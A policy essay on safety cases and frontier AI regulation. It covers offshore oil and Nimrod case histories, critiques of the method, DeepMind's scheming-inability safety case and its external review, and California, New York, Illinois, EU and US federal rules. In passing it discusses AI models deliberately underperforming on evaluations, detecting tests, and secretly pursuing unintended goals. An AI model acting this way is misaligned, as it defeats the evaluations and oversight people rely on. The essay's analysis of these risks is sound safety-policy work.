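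The two documents also differ in what happens when they are weak. The benefits office can complete its PIA even if it admits there that outsiders could easily read applicants' files. But where a regulator has to accept a safety case, an unpersuasive one stops the activity. A company can also write a safety case only for its own managers, who may find it as easy to ignore as a PIA.

The threat of refusal works much like the threat of a lawsuit over an EIS. A company may respond by improving its design, or by paying a consultant for a more persuasive document if that costs less. The power to refuse works best when a persuasive document can't get a bad design approved.

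### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety cases often have three parts: a claim about the system, evidence for the claim, and an argument for why the evidence is good enough. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) explains this format and applies it to AI.

Suppose an oil company claims that everyone on a platform could reach a lifeboat during a fire. That claim is too broad to test directly, so the company splits it into three: workers can hear the alarm everywhere, the escape route stays passable for 30 minutes, and the lifeboats have enough seats. The split is part of the argument, and it works only if the three smaller claims cover everything that matters.

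The company can count the seats and measure the alarm. For the escape route, it tests a sample of the wall in a furnace, and the sample lasts 40 minutes. This result supports the claim only if the sample resembles the wall on the platform and the furnace resembles a real fire. The company should state both assumptions so that a reviewer can challenge them.

Safety engineers use the word "defeater" for a reason the argument might fail. Here, smoke could fill the route after five minutes. The furnace result would still be accurate, but the workers couldn't get out. A good safety case lists the defeaters its authors have found and explains how they dealt with each one.

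### An AI example

Goemans and colleagues outline a safety case that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattack because it isn't capable enough to help attackers much. This is an inability argument, which doesn't depend on safeguards such as filters. One part concerns someone without technical expertise who wants to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. The developer claims the model can't help this person find or exploit software weaknesses as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.

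Nobody can safely test this on a real power grid, so evaluators use puzzles in which the solver searches a practice system for a hidden string of text. The developer has to use expert judgment or experiments with people of known skill to show that the puzzles are a good substitute for a real attack. Goemans and colleagues provide no scores, so the ones below are invented.

| Group or limit | Puzzles out of 100 |
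|---|---|
| Novices with internet search only | 10 |
| Novices with the model | 18 |
| Novices with the model at its best | 25 |
| Developer's limit | 30 |
| Apprentices with internet search only | 40 |

The threshold for harm is 40, because a novice who solves that many puzzles is performing like an apprentice. Before relying on a low score, the developer has to try hard to get the best out of the model. It improves the prompts, gives the model tools such as a web browser, and trains it further on similar puzzles, which raises the novices' score from 18 to 25. Users may discover better methods after release, so the developer sets its limit lower, at 30. The model passes because the novices' score is below that limit.

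Six months later, someone publishes software that lets the model work on a puzzle for hours by itself, and novices who use it solve 45. The developer's measurements are still correct, but its claim is now false, because the safety case allowed for a gain of almost 15 points and the new software added 20. A lower limit would have prevented this, but the developer can't reliably tell how low to set it, and an extremely cautious limit would rule out many useful models.

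Goemans and colleagues raise other objections themselves. Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose puzzles the model is bad at. A hostile government may be able to make the model more capable by training it further on private data. A model could also underperform on purpose. Goemans and colleagues considered this very unlikely for the models of 2024, but some newer models often detect when they are being tested. A margin is little help against deliberate underperformance, because the score is then a poor measure of what the model can do.

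Developers can't test for attacks unlike any seen before, so the template relies on them to watch for such attacks and take the model offline if necessary. Feakins and colleagues object that this part of the template goes from a claim to evidence with no argument in between. They are right, and the problem goes beyond notation, because monitoring may limit the damage from a new kind of attack but can't show that the model won't enable one. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could spread before the developer reacts, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model.

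### Piper Alpha and the offshore rule

On July 6, 1988, flammable vapor leaked from a pump on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, and exploded, killing 167 people. At the time, the government regulated platforms through detailed technical rules. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp write in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?* that companies had little incentive to study the particular dangers of each workplace.

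Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations. The first was to require operators to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). The government adopted this in regulations in 1992. Operators had to show that they managed safety adequately and that they had reduced, or would reduce, the risk of major accidents as far as was reasonably practicable. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, then decided whether to accept each case. After November 30, 1995, it was illegal to operate an installation without an accepted safety case.

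HSE evaluated the first two years of the regulations in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), using its own records and surveys by Aberdeen University. Companies had submitted all 216 cases for existing installations on time. HSE's assessors sent companies written notes about problems they found, including 13 that a company had to resolve before HSE would accept its case and 575 that might prevent acceptance. In a limited sample of cases, about 10 percent of the notes led to tangible safety improvements, 45 percent led companies to clarify their arguments, and 45 percent led them to supply more information.

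Most of the notes therefore changed only the paperwork. But HSE could identify specific physical changes, which no one has managed to do for PIAs. One operator replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform. Another agreed to add heat protection along the routes to the lifeboats. The owner of a drilling rig withdrew its case and stopped marketing the rig in the UK after HSE objected that it had not shown the risks to be tolerable. The major changes cost between about £10,000 and £8 million each. No dispute had reached a final refusal by March 1995, so the threat of one seems to have been enough.

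HSE thought its indirect influence might have been at least as great, because companies that expected close scrutiny had reason to fix problems first. One manager said the regulations "forced us to go back to first principles". HSE's view is plausible, but the disaster also gave companies a strong reason to act. Aberdeen University surveyed 21 companies, of which nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety and ten named Cullen's report as the main influence.

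The regime also had a familiar problem with timing. HSE received 13 cases for installations still at the design stage, and worried that some had arrived too late for its assessment to make much difference. Some of those projects were already well advanced when the rule took effect. HSE also observed that details emerge as a project develops, so a detailed case will almost inevitably come late.

### Accidents after the rule

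HSE used figures from the safety cases for 13 installations to estimate expected deaths before and after the planned safety work. The projected total fell by about 70 percent, from 4 a year to 1.19, and three older platforms accounted for most of the reduction. HSE cautioned that other laws, new technology and business reasons had probably contributed to the improvement.

Acheampong and colleagues counted oil and gas leaks from 1995 to 2011. Such leaks can cause fires like the one on Piper Alpha. After accounting for water depth and the age, type and location of installations, they found that leaks fell by 3.2 percent a year. They interpret this as a sign that companies and the regulator were reducing risks in line with the safety case regime.

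The study can't show that the rule caused the decline. Its data begin after the regulations took effect, and it has no comparison group of installations without safety cases. When Acheampong and colleagues added the price of oil to their main model, the estimated decline shrank to 0.8 percent a year and was no longer statistically significant. Oil prices rose during much of the period, so their effect is hard to separate from the effect of time.

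The yearly estimates don't fit a steady improvement either. Leaks stayed close to their 1995 level until about 2005, then fell to around 40 percent below it in 2008–10. A 1992 rule could take that long to work, but so much else changed in the meantime that it is hard to credit the rule. (The estimate for 2011 is more than four times the 1995 level, which conflicts with the decline the paper describes and may be an error.) The most serious leaks did become much rarer, falling from 19 in 1997–98 to an average of 3.6 in 2011–12.

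The offshore rule clearly changed some platforms. How many accidents it prevented is unknown.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The Royal Air Force's Nimrod reconnaissance plane had a safety case that was about 18 months old on September 2, 2006, when one of the planes (serial number XV230) caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in midair. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a compartment that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

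Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) reported the findings of the official inquiry he led into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230. According to passages quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the aircraft's safety case took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and "missed the key dangers". The people who prepared it widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The review concluded that the loss was avoidable and that the safety case had been the best opportunity to prevent it, according to the summary reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

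In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) explained how the process had failed. The Ministry of Defence outsourced the whole safety case to the plane's manufacturer. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in it, and very few knew it existed. The handover and approval took place during a PowerPoint presentation, when 40 percent of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that later destroyed the plane.

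This was paper compliance, but with a worse consequence than a thin PIA usually has. The State Department's seven-paragraph PIA taught readers almost nothing about the passport chip, but the Nimrod's safety case led its readers to believe, wrongly, that the plane was safe. Haddon-Cave said that military safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security.

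The Nimrod apparently had no outside regulator comparable to HSE, which may explain part of the difference from the oil platforms. But a regulator's acceptance is not complete protection. When Lord Cullen later led an inquiry into a fatal train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, he heard that railway companies relied on consultants and wrote safety cases mainly to comply with the rules. A former railway inspector told him that auditors checked whether companies followed their accepted safety cases but seldom asked whether they were any good.

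Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted to keep them. He recommended that the military write them itself, keep them short and give a major role to the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would think about managing risks instead of assuming safety. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence has since considered and rejected risk cases.

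### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who studies accidents, thinks better habits won't solve the problem because the task itself is wrong. In her slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she argues that people can always make a case that something is safe, whether it is or not. An engineer who sets out to prove that a plane is safe will show confirmation bias, looking for evidence of safety and interpreting doubtful results favorably.

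Leveson also writes that there is "almost no evidence" that safety cases are effective. The offshore record provides some evidence, but its accident figures are too weak to refute her. She goes too far when she says that the Nimrod inquiry placed primary responsibility on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave listed the safety case as one of seven factors, along with poor design, a history of fuel leaks, and budget cuts.

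Defenders of safety cases largely accept the charge of confirmation bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call it a credible objection, but they reject another common criticism, that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research finding that writing a safety case without this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

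The disagreement is mainly about what to do instead. Leveson (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, argued that regulators should require companies to follow a specific process so that they can't choose which information to show. In the same thread, Peter Ladkin, a professor in Germany, asked why the engineers who certify civil aircraft don't suffer badly from the same bias.

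Ladkin's question is a good one because people who follow a required process still have to use their judgment. Section 208 lists what a PIA must cover, but the State Department still left out the risks of its radio chip. However, requiring people to look for danger may work better than requiring them to demonstrate safety. Leveson's slides describe an analysis of a US missile defense system that began with the ways it could launch a missile by accident. The analysts found so many that testing and deployment stopped for six months. This is Leveson's account of her own method, but it is an unusually clear example of an assessment that delayed a project.

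Companies and regulators can use the same idea without giving up safety cases. They can have someone argue that the system is unsafe and see which argument is stronger. They can also use independent reviewers, as long as the reviewers are skilled enough to challenge the reasoning and don't just check that the document is complete. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists a related criticism by the legal scholar Rena Steinzor, that safety cases depend on the regulatory culture around them. A regulator that is short of staff or reluctant to confront companies may accept whatever it receives.

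Safety cases also need regular updates, because a case that is right when its authors finish it can be wrong a few years later. The Nimrod's leaks became more dangerous as the plane aged and flew more missions. Offshore operators originally had to resubmit their cases every three years, but the government later relaxed this requirement. An update helps only if the authors are willing to reconsider their conclusion, so it works best with independent review.

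### Safety cases for frontier AI

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, which are their published policies on dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind has also published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave outsiders something concrete to challenge. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) challenged it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, with a team of six each working about one day a week for three months.

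DeepMind claimed that Gemini could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. To do this, it argued, a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and an understanding of its own situation. It cited tests as evidence that Gemini lacked these abilities.

The reviewers disputed the need for exceptional stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital cost it more than $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got past ordinary controls without stealth. CrowdStrike is a strong counterexample. Knight Capital is weaker, because its loss was well below the $1 billion the reviewers used to define severe financial harm. Both were accidents, whereas DeepMind was writing about deliberate harm, but they show how much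 damage one change can do under normal supervision.

Barrett and colleagues considered the test results moderate evidence that Gemini did poorly on the tasks DeepMind had chosen, but only weak evidence that it lacked the two abilities in real use. They then gave three counterarguments: the tests could not support DeepMind's conclusion, DeepMind relied too much on human oversight, and testing a product is not enough without evidence about how the company operates.

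DeepMind's safety case also left out basic information. It did not define severe harm. It covered "internal deployment", the company's own use of the model, but didn't say whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. If no decision depended on it, it could hardly have changed the model or how the company used it.

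If DeepMind published its argument only as research, the review was rather harsh, because the reviewers applied the standards for a real deployment decision. Some of their complaints were about departures from a format that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had helped develop. They also praised DeepMind for explaining its argument more openly than most developers do, and noted that they could review it only because the company had published it.

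More recently, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a sample safety case for a company called RobotCorp, with a table of objections to it. One objection is that the main claim uses a target of 1 in 10,000 without deriving it. Goemans and colleagues had avoided numerical targets because they thought nobody could yet measure such risks reliably. Another objection, rated high and left unresolved in the paper, is that an AI system may act faster than its overseers can respond.

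Listing unresolved objections is better than hiding them, and the paper cautions that an open objection doesn't mean the case will fail. But the Nimrod's safety case also left risks open, and the people responsible approved it anyway. The list is useful only if someone with the power to withhold approval reads it and insists on answers.

Feakins and colleagues complain more broadly that safety cases for frontier AI usually come after development and justify releasing a finished model. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, not just because the test planes didn't crash. Ibrahim Habli, one of the three authors, also co-wrote the earlier reply, which rejected the same criticism of safety cases in general as a false premise.

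They want developers to start the safety case before training. A developer could then change its training methods to limit what a model learns about chemical or biological weapons, or reconsider a design that would make the model's reasoning harder to follow. After training, the developer can still add filters or restrict access, but changing the model's design or training may mean repeating much of the work.

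Developers may have to make more of these choices as models improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early cases would rely on inability arguments, which stop working once a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous. In the cyberattack example, a developer whose model scores 50 can't pass by improving its inability argument. It has to build safeguards it can defend, restrict who uses the model, or keep it off the market.

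## What frontier AI laws and proposals require

No federal or state law in the United States requires a safety case, so a developer whose safety case is unconvincing can still release its model. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish a safety policy and summaries of their risk assessments. The European Union goes further by allowing its regulator to order a company to take a model off the market.

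The table compares these laws with the federal government's voluntary scheme for early access to models and with two proposals from November 2026. One is from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the other is the British government's Manchester Compact.

| Instrument | When the assessment is due | What the public sees | Who reviews it, and with what power | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
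| California SB 53 | By release; summaries on internal use about every three months | Safety policy and summary of assessments, but nothing on internal use | A state office receives the internal-use summaries and can't refuse a model | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | A state office can write rules but can't refuse a model | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
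| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same, plus a redacted audit from 2028 | A private auditor checks compliance once a year | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code | Before release, with lighter checks during development | Summaries, where needed | The European Commission can order changes or a withdrawal | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
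| US federal framework | No duty; government access up to 30 days before release | Nothing required | The government, which has used export controls to force a withdrawal | None under the framework itself |
| Amodei's proposal | At the start of training and of internal deployment | Serious incidents | Licensed testers and evaluators inside the company; the government could block a model | Blocked training, use or release |
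| Manchester Compact | Not yet specified | Risks and incidents | "Independent checks", with no stated power | Not yet specified |

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It puts its main duties on large frontier developers, defined as companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, reprinted in AGORA, a database of AI laws).

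The law concerns catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

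Each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and limits these risks, and must follow it. The law lists ten topics for the framework, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, but the developer sets those thresholds.

The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it deploys a new model. A summary posted on launch day therefore complies, although by then training is over and customers are waiting. If AI developers behave like federal agencies that complete their PIAs late, assessments on this schedule will mostly lead to small changes, such as another filter, and rarely to a different way of training the model.

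"Deploying" means making the model available to outsiders, so a model that stays inside the company needs no public report. Instead, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The law sets no deadline for assessing a model before internal deployment begins, so a developer could start using a new model for its own research in January and first tell the state about the risks in March.

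These summaries are confidential. The office must review reports of safety incidents, but the law does not require it to review the summaries or give it the power to object to what they describe. OMB was in a similar position with PIAs and mostly counted them.

A developer faces a fine of up to $1 million for each violation, and only the state attorney general can sue. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, $1 million is 0.01 percent. Most of the violations concern documents, such as a missing report or a misleading statement, but a developer can also be fined for its conduct if it breaks its own framework.

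If a developer promises not to release any model that lets novices solve more than 30 of 100 hacking puzzles, and then releases one that lets them solve 45, the attorney general can sue. If the developer had promised only to "take the score into account", the same release would not have broken its promise. The law therefore gives developers a reason to make vague promises, much as publication gives agencies a reason to write bland PIAs.

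The law also lets a developer change its promise without anyone's permission. The developer has 30 days to publish the modified framework with a justification, so it could apparently raise the limit to 50, release the model and explain the change a month later. A court might not accept this, and journalists would probably notice.

In passing SB 53, the legislature found that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, though not all of them reported enough. The law may therefore change little about what a company builds if it already had a detailed framework. It should matter more for a company that published little or that wants to abandon its framework quietly.

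The whistleblower rules are more promising. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. A safety researcher whose manager overrules a warning can therefore credibly threaten to report it outside the company. Taylor thought biologists gained influence over engineers under NEPA in roughly the same way.

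### What New York took out

The RAISE Act, New York's counterpart, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required safety protocols before release, required annual reviews, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

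The final version of New York's RAISE Act drops the ban on unsafe release and cuts the maximum fines to a tenth of their earlier level. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026. The text in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals and replaces the earlier article.

The one prohibition that remains bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and includes nothing about whether the model is safe. The penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a whole year, plus any unpaid fees.

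This is a major loss, because the original bar on releases that posed an "unreasonable risk" was a rule about outcomes. The attorney general could have sued over a dangerous release even if the developer had filed every document on time. There was a reasonable case against the bar, since "unreasonable risk" is vague and a developer might not know whether a court would agree with its judgment. Legislators could have dealt with that by having a regulator decide before release whether the risk was unreasonable, but they removed the bar instead.

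Much of the rest follows California's law word for word, with a few improvements. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Developers need the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services to submit internal-use summaries on any schedule other than quarterly, and the office can share the summaries with other government bodies. Developers pay the office's costs. However, the final text has no equivalent of California's whistleblower protections.

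The shorter deadline helps only with events that count as critical safety incidents. In all three states, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) doesn't count until someone has died or been injured as a result. By then, a report within 72 hours may be of little use.

New York's main advantage over California is that its new office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, such as asking developers to send it their frameworks. The office could use these powers as actively as CEQ once used its own, or as little as OMB did with PIAs. Even an active office will have to rely on asking for more information, because the law doesn't let it reject a model.

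### Illinois's auditors

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, but annual audits don't begin until 2028, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley, another law firm, describes the audits in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) as a move from relying on developers' own documents to independent verification.

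Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks and reports. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the framework is good or whether a particular model is safe, so a developer can pass by following a weak framework.

British railway audits had the same gap before the Ladbroke Grove crash, but they at least checked companies against safety cases that a regulator had accepted. Illinois does not require anyone to accept a developer's framework.

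The developer chooses and pays the auditor. To limit this conflict of interest, the law forbids either party from having a financial interest in the other and bars payment that depends on the result. It also requires auditors to have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. But an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has an incentive to be lenient. New York City's hiring law also relies on auditors that companies choose, and its weak enforcement shows that a city or state still has to check whether audits happen.

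Auditors can see unredacted material, although the developer may make them read it on its premises and restrict their notes. Within 30 days of getting the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also gets the redacted copy. If officials ask to see the report, the developer can still redact what it says it must to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, so the state relies on an auditor whose full findings it may never read.

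The audit looks more useful in requiring a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether the developer has given senior staff the authority to carry out its safety policy. Bamberger and Mulligan thought the privacy officer's authority was the main reason Homeland Security wrote better privacy impact assessments than the State Department. An outside auditor who reported each year that a company's head of safety had no real power would give the public information that a risk assessment probably wouldn't.

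The audit comes once a year, so it can't stop a release. A developer that launches three models between audits might not learn of a mistake until all three are in use.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the state laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if the developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of the state laws' threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. Because companies plan their computing in advance, the Commission can learn about a model before its training ends.

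Article 55 of the Act requires developers of these models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. One way to comply is to follow the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but Article 55 applies whether or not a company signs.

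A company that signs agrees to do a full risk assessment before release and lighter checks at points during development that it sets in advance. It then sends the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and what could invalidate that explanation. The report is close to a safety case with a list of defeaters. The company also agrees not to continue developing, releasing or using a model unless it judges the risks acceptable.

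The public sees less of this information in the EU than in California. DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that SB 53 requires companies to disclose information publicly, while the EU AI Act requires them to send similar information to regulators. The EU code calls for published summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

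Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model or hire experts to test it, and require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. A company with $10 billion in revenue could face a fine of $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for a single violation. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

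The company decides whether its own risks are acceptable, as it does under Europe's data protection rules, and this has been a weakness of past impact assessments. The AI Act handles it better than those rules do, because the AI Office gets a signatory's report even if the company rates the remaining risk as low.

Timing is the more serious weakness. The report is normally due when the model goes on sale, and the company doesn't have to wait for a reply. If the AI Office finds a serious flaw a month later, thousands of businesses may already have built products on the model, and withdrawing it would hurt them as well as the developer. Britain's offshore regulator had more influence over new platforms because a company couldn't operate one until the regulator had accepted its safety case. The Commission could partly make up for the timing by questioning developers as soon as they notify it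 of a model, if it has staff who know what to ask.

### A power to stop a release without a public assessment

The US federal approach is nearly the opposite of California's. In June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, as Lawfare explains in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

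On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare described this as licensing in practice, which seems fair, since a company that ignores a request now knows it may be forced to withdraw its models.

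A government can therefore stop a model without requiring anyone to publish an assessment of it. Export law makes this fairly easy. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that privacy groups used to sue over missing PIAs. The Commerce Department doesn't have to invite comments on such a decision, and a company has little chance of overturning it in court.

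In the simple model, a forced withdrawal is a very large P, and it should make developers more careful. But they need to know what to be careful about. Britain's offshore regulator told companies which problems to fix. If the US government keeps its reasons private, other developers can't tell which feature of a model to change, and outsiders can't tell whether officials acted on a danger or for political reasons. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was still withholding information about how the framework works.

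There is good reason to keep some of this secret, because a public explanation of how a model could help someone build a weapon would be dangerous. But the government could publish the type of risk, the test the model failed and what the developer did about it, without the details an attacker would need.

The framework also starts late, allowing 30 days where one federal agency allowed 90 for a privacy impact assessment before authorization. A developer can't retrain a large model in 30 days, so the likely results are extra safeguards, a delay or a refusal. A later president could also drop the framework, which rests on an executive order, as easily as President Trump revoked the order behind the Council on Environmental Quality's environmental regulations.

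Meanwhile, a December 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hinder a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). If those challenges succeed before Congress passes its own law, federal officials could still block a model, but there might be no American law requiring its developer to explain the risks.

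### Amodei's proposal

Amodei wants Congress to require assessments and also give the government a defined power to act on them. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for slowing down. Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) gives the main points:

- Developers would assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or deploying one internally. They would have to disclose serious incidents and share sensitive information with independent evaluators or regulators.
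- Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test models for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal deployment.
- Evaluators would work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access".
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
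- Another rule would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

For the speed limit, Amodei suggests a waiting period before a much more capable model can help build its successors. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) gives the period as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic says it already waits 14 days.

This is the best-timed of the instruments. Canceling or redesigning a training run costs far less before the company has paid for it, and an assessment at internal deployment covers the period that California leaves to a quarterly summary. The drawback, as with other early assessments, is that less is known. Nobody can say exactly what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so the first assessment has to be a forecast, which the developer has to revise when the results come in.

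The waiting period looks long enough for a serious review. The six people who examined Google DeepMind's safety case each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly 78 working days in total. Working full time, the same team would have needed less than three weeks. But they would need the documents on the first day, and a waiting period does not by itself require the developer to fix anything. It would be more effective if the government could extend it until the developer had answered the reviewers' main objections.

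The rule would also need to define "significantly greater capabilities", because a developer might avoid the wait by training a series of models that are each only slightly better than the last. Federal agencies escaped the rules on high-impact AI by reclassifying their software, and a company with billions of dollars at stake would have a stronger incentive to look for a way around the rule, so someone other than the developer should decide which models count.

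Embedded evaluators could help with this because they would see results that never reach a formal report. But they would need more expertise than many government inspectors in meat plants had. Evaluators who work beside the same engineers for years may also become reluctant to embarrass them. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and that a White House accord on superintelligence advocated similar steps. So far, these arrangements depend on companies' consent.

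The proposal requires the government to follow a well-defined process before blocking a model, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic has an obvious interest in this after losing the use of its two best models in June. The requirement is still right, because a regulator that has to give reasons also tells other developers what to change.

### Regulatory capture and other objections

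David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, AIAIAI.FYI reports. The term usually means that a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control. In September, Sacks had made a related argument that AI companies don't need the government's permission to slow down, according to Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026).

Companies can slow down on their own, and whether they do is a fair test of whether they mean what they say. But a law may still be needed, because a company that waits 90 days while its rivals don't may lose customers and investors without making the world much safer. Stanton reports Amodei's reply that a single careless company could endanger the public even if most of the others were safe. For the same reason, a voluntary framework is weak in the cases that matter most.

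The capture charge is more convincing against some parts of the plan than others. A cap on how fast the whole industry advances could help the leading companies, including Anthropic, keep their lead. Rich companies can also pay for expensive tests more easily. But few companies would try to hurt competitors by proposing a power to block their own training runs. Lawmakers can reduce the risk of capture by exempting small companies, as the three states partly do with their $500 million threshold, and by having officials write the tests.

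Critics from both the right and the left object to the companies' role in writing the rules. Carney's *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026), in the conservative Washington Examiner, argued that big business doesn't need to capture regulations it created. Noah's *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026), in the liberal New Republic, called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed but opposed leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The state laws give these critics some support, because the laws largely require what leading developers say they were already doing.

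Other critics want stricter rules than the companies might choose. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked for safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and checks before companies use models internally as well as before they release them. The coalition also asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. A government standard would fix the problem with the Illinois audits, since auditors could check a developer against a standard the developer hadn't written.

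Anthropic's lobbying complicates its position. In October, Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported that the company had given lawmakers a draft bill limiting government action against advanced models to cases of imminent, catastrophic risk. Critics said it would let technology companies dictate acceptable body counts. That criticism applies to any numerical threshold, including the states' figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries. The word "imminent" is a bigger problem because a model that a company hasn't trained yet can hardly pose an imminent danger. A strict version of the test would therefore prevent the government from blocking risky training, while Amodei's November plan would let the government block it if the risk to the public were "unacceptable".

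Another worry is that American rules would let China catch up. Amodei proposes combining regulation at home with export controls on chips, limits on China's access to foreign data centers, and better protection for model weights. If the controls work, this may preserve a lead large enough to allow a short wait.

Other AI executives have taken positions like Amodei's. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day. OpenAI's leaders came closest to the offshore model. According to AIAIAI.FYI, they said labs should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems.

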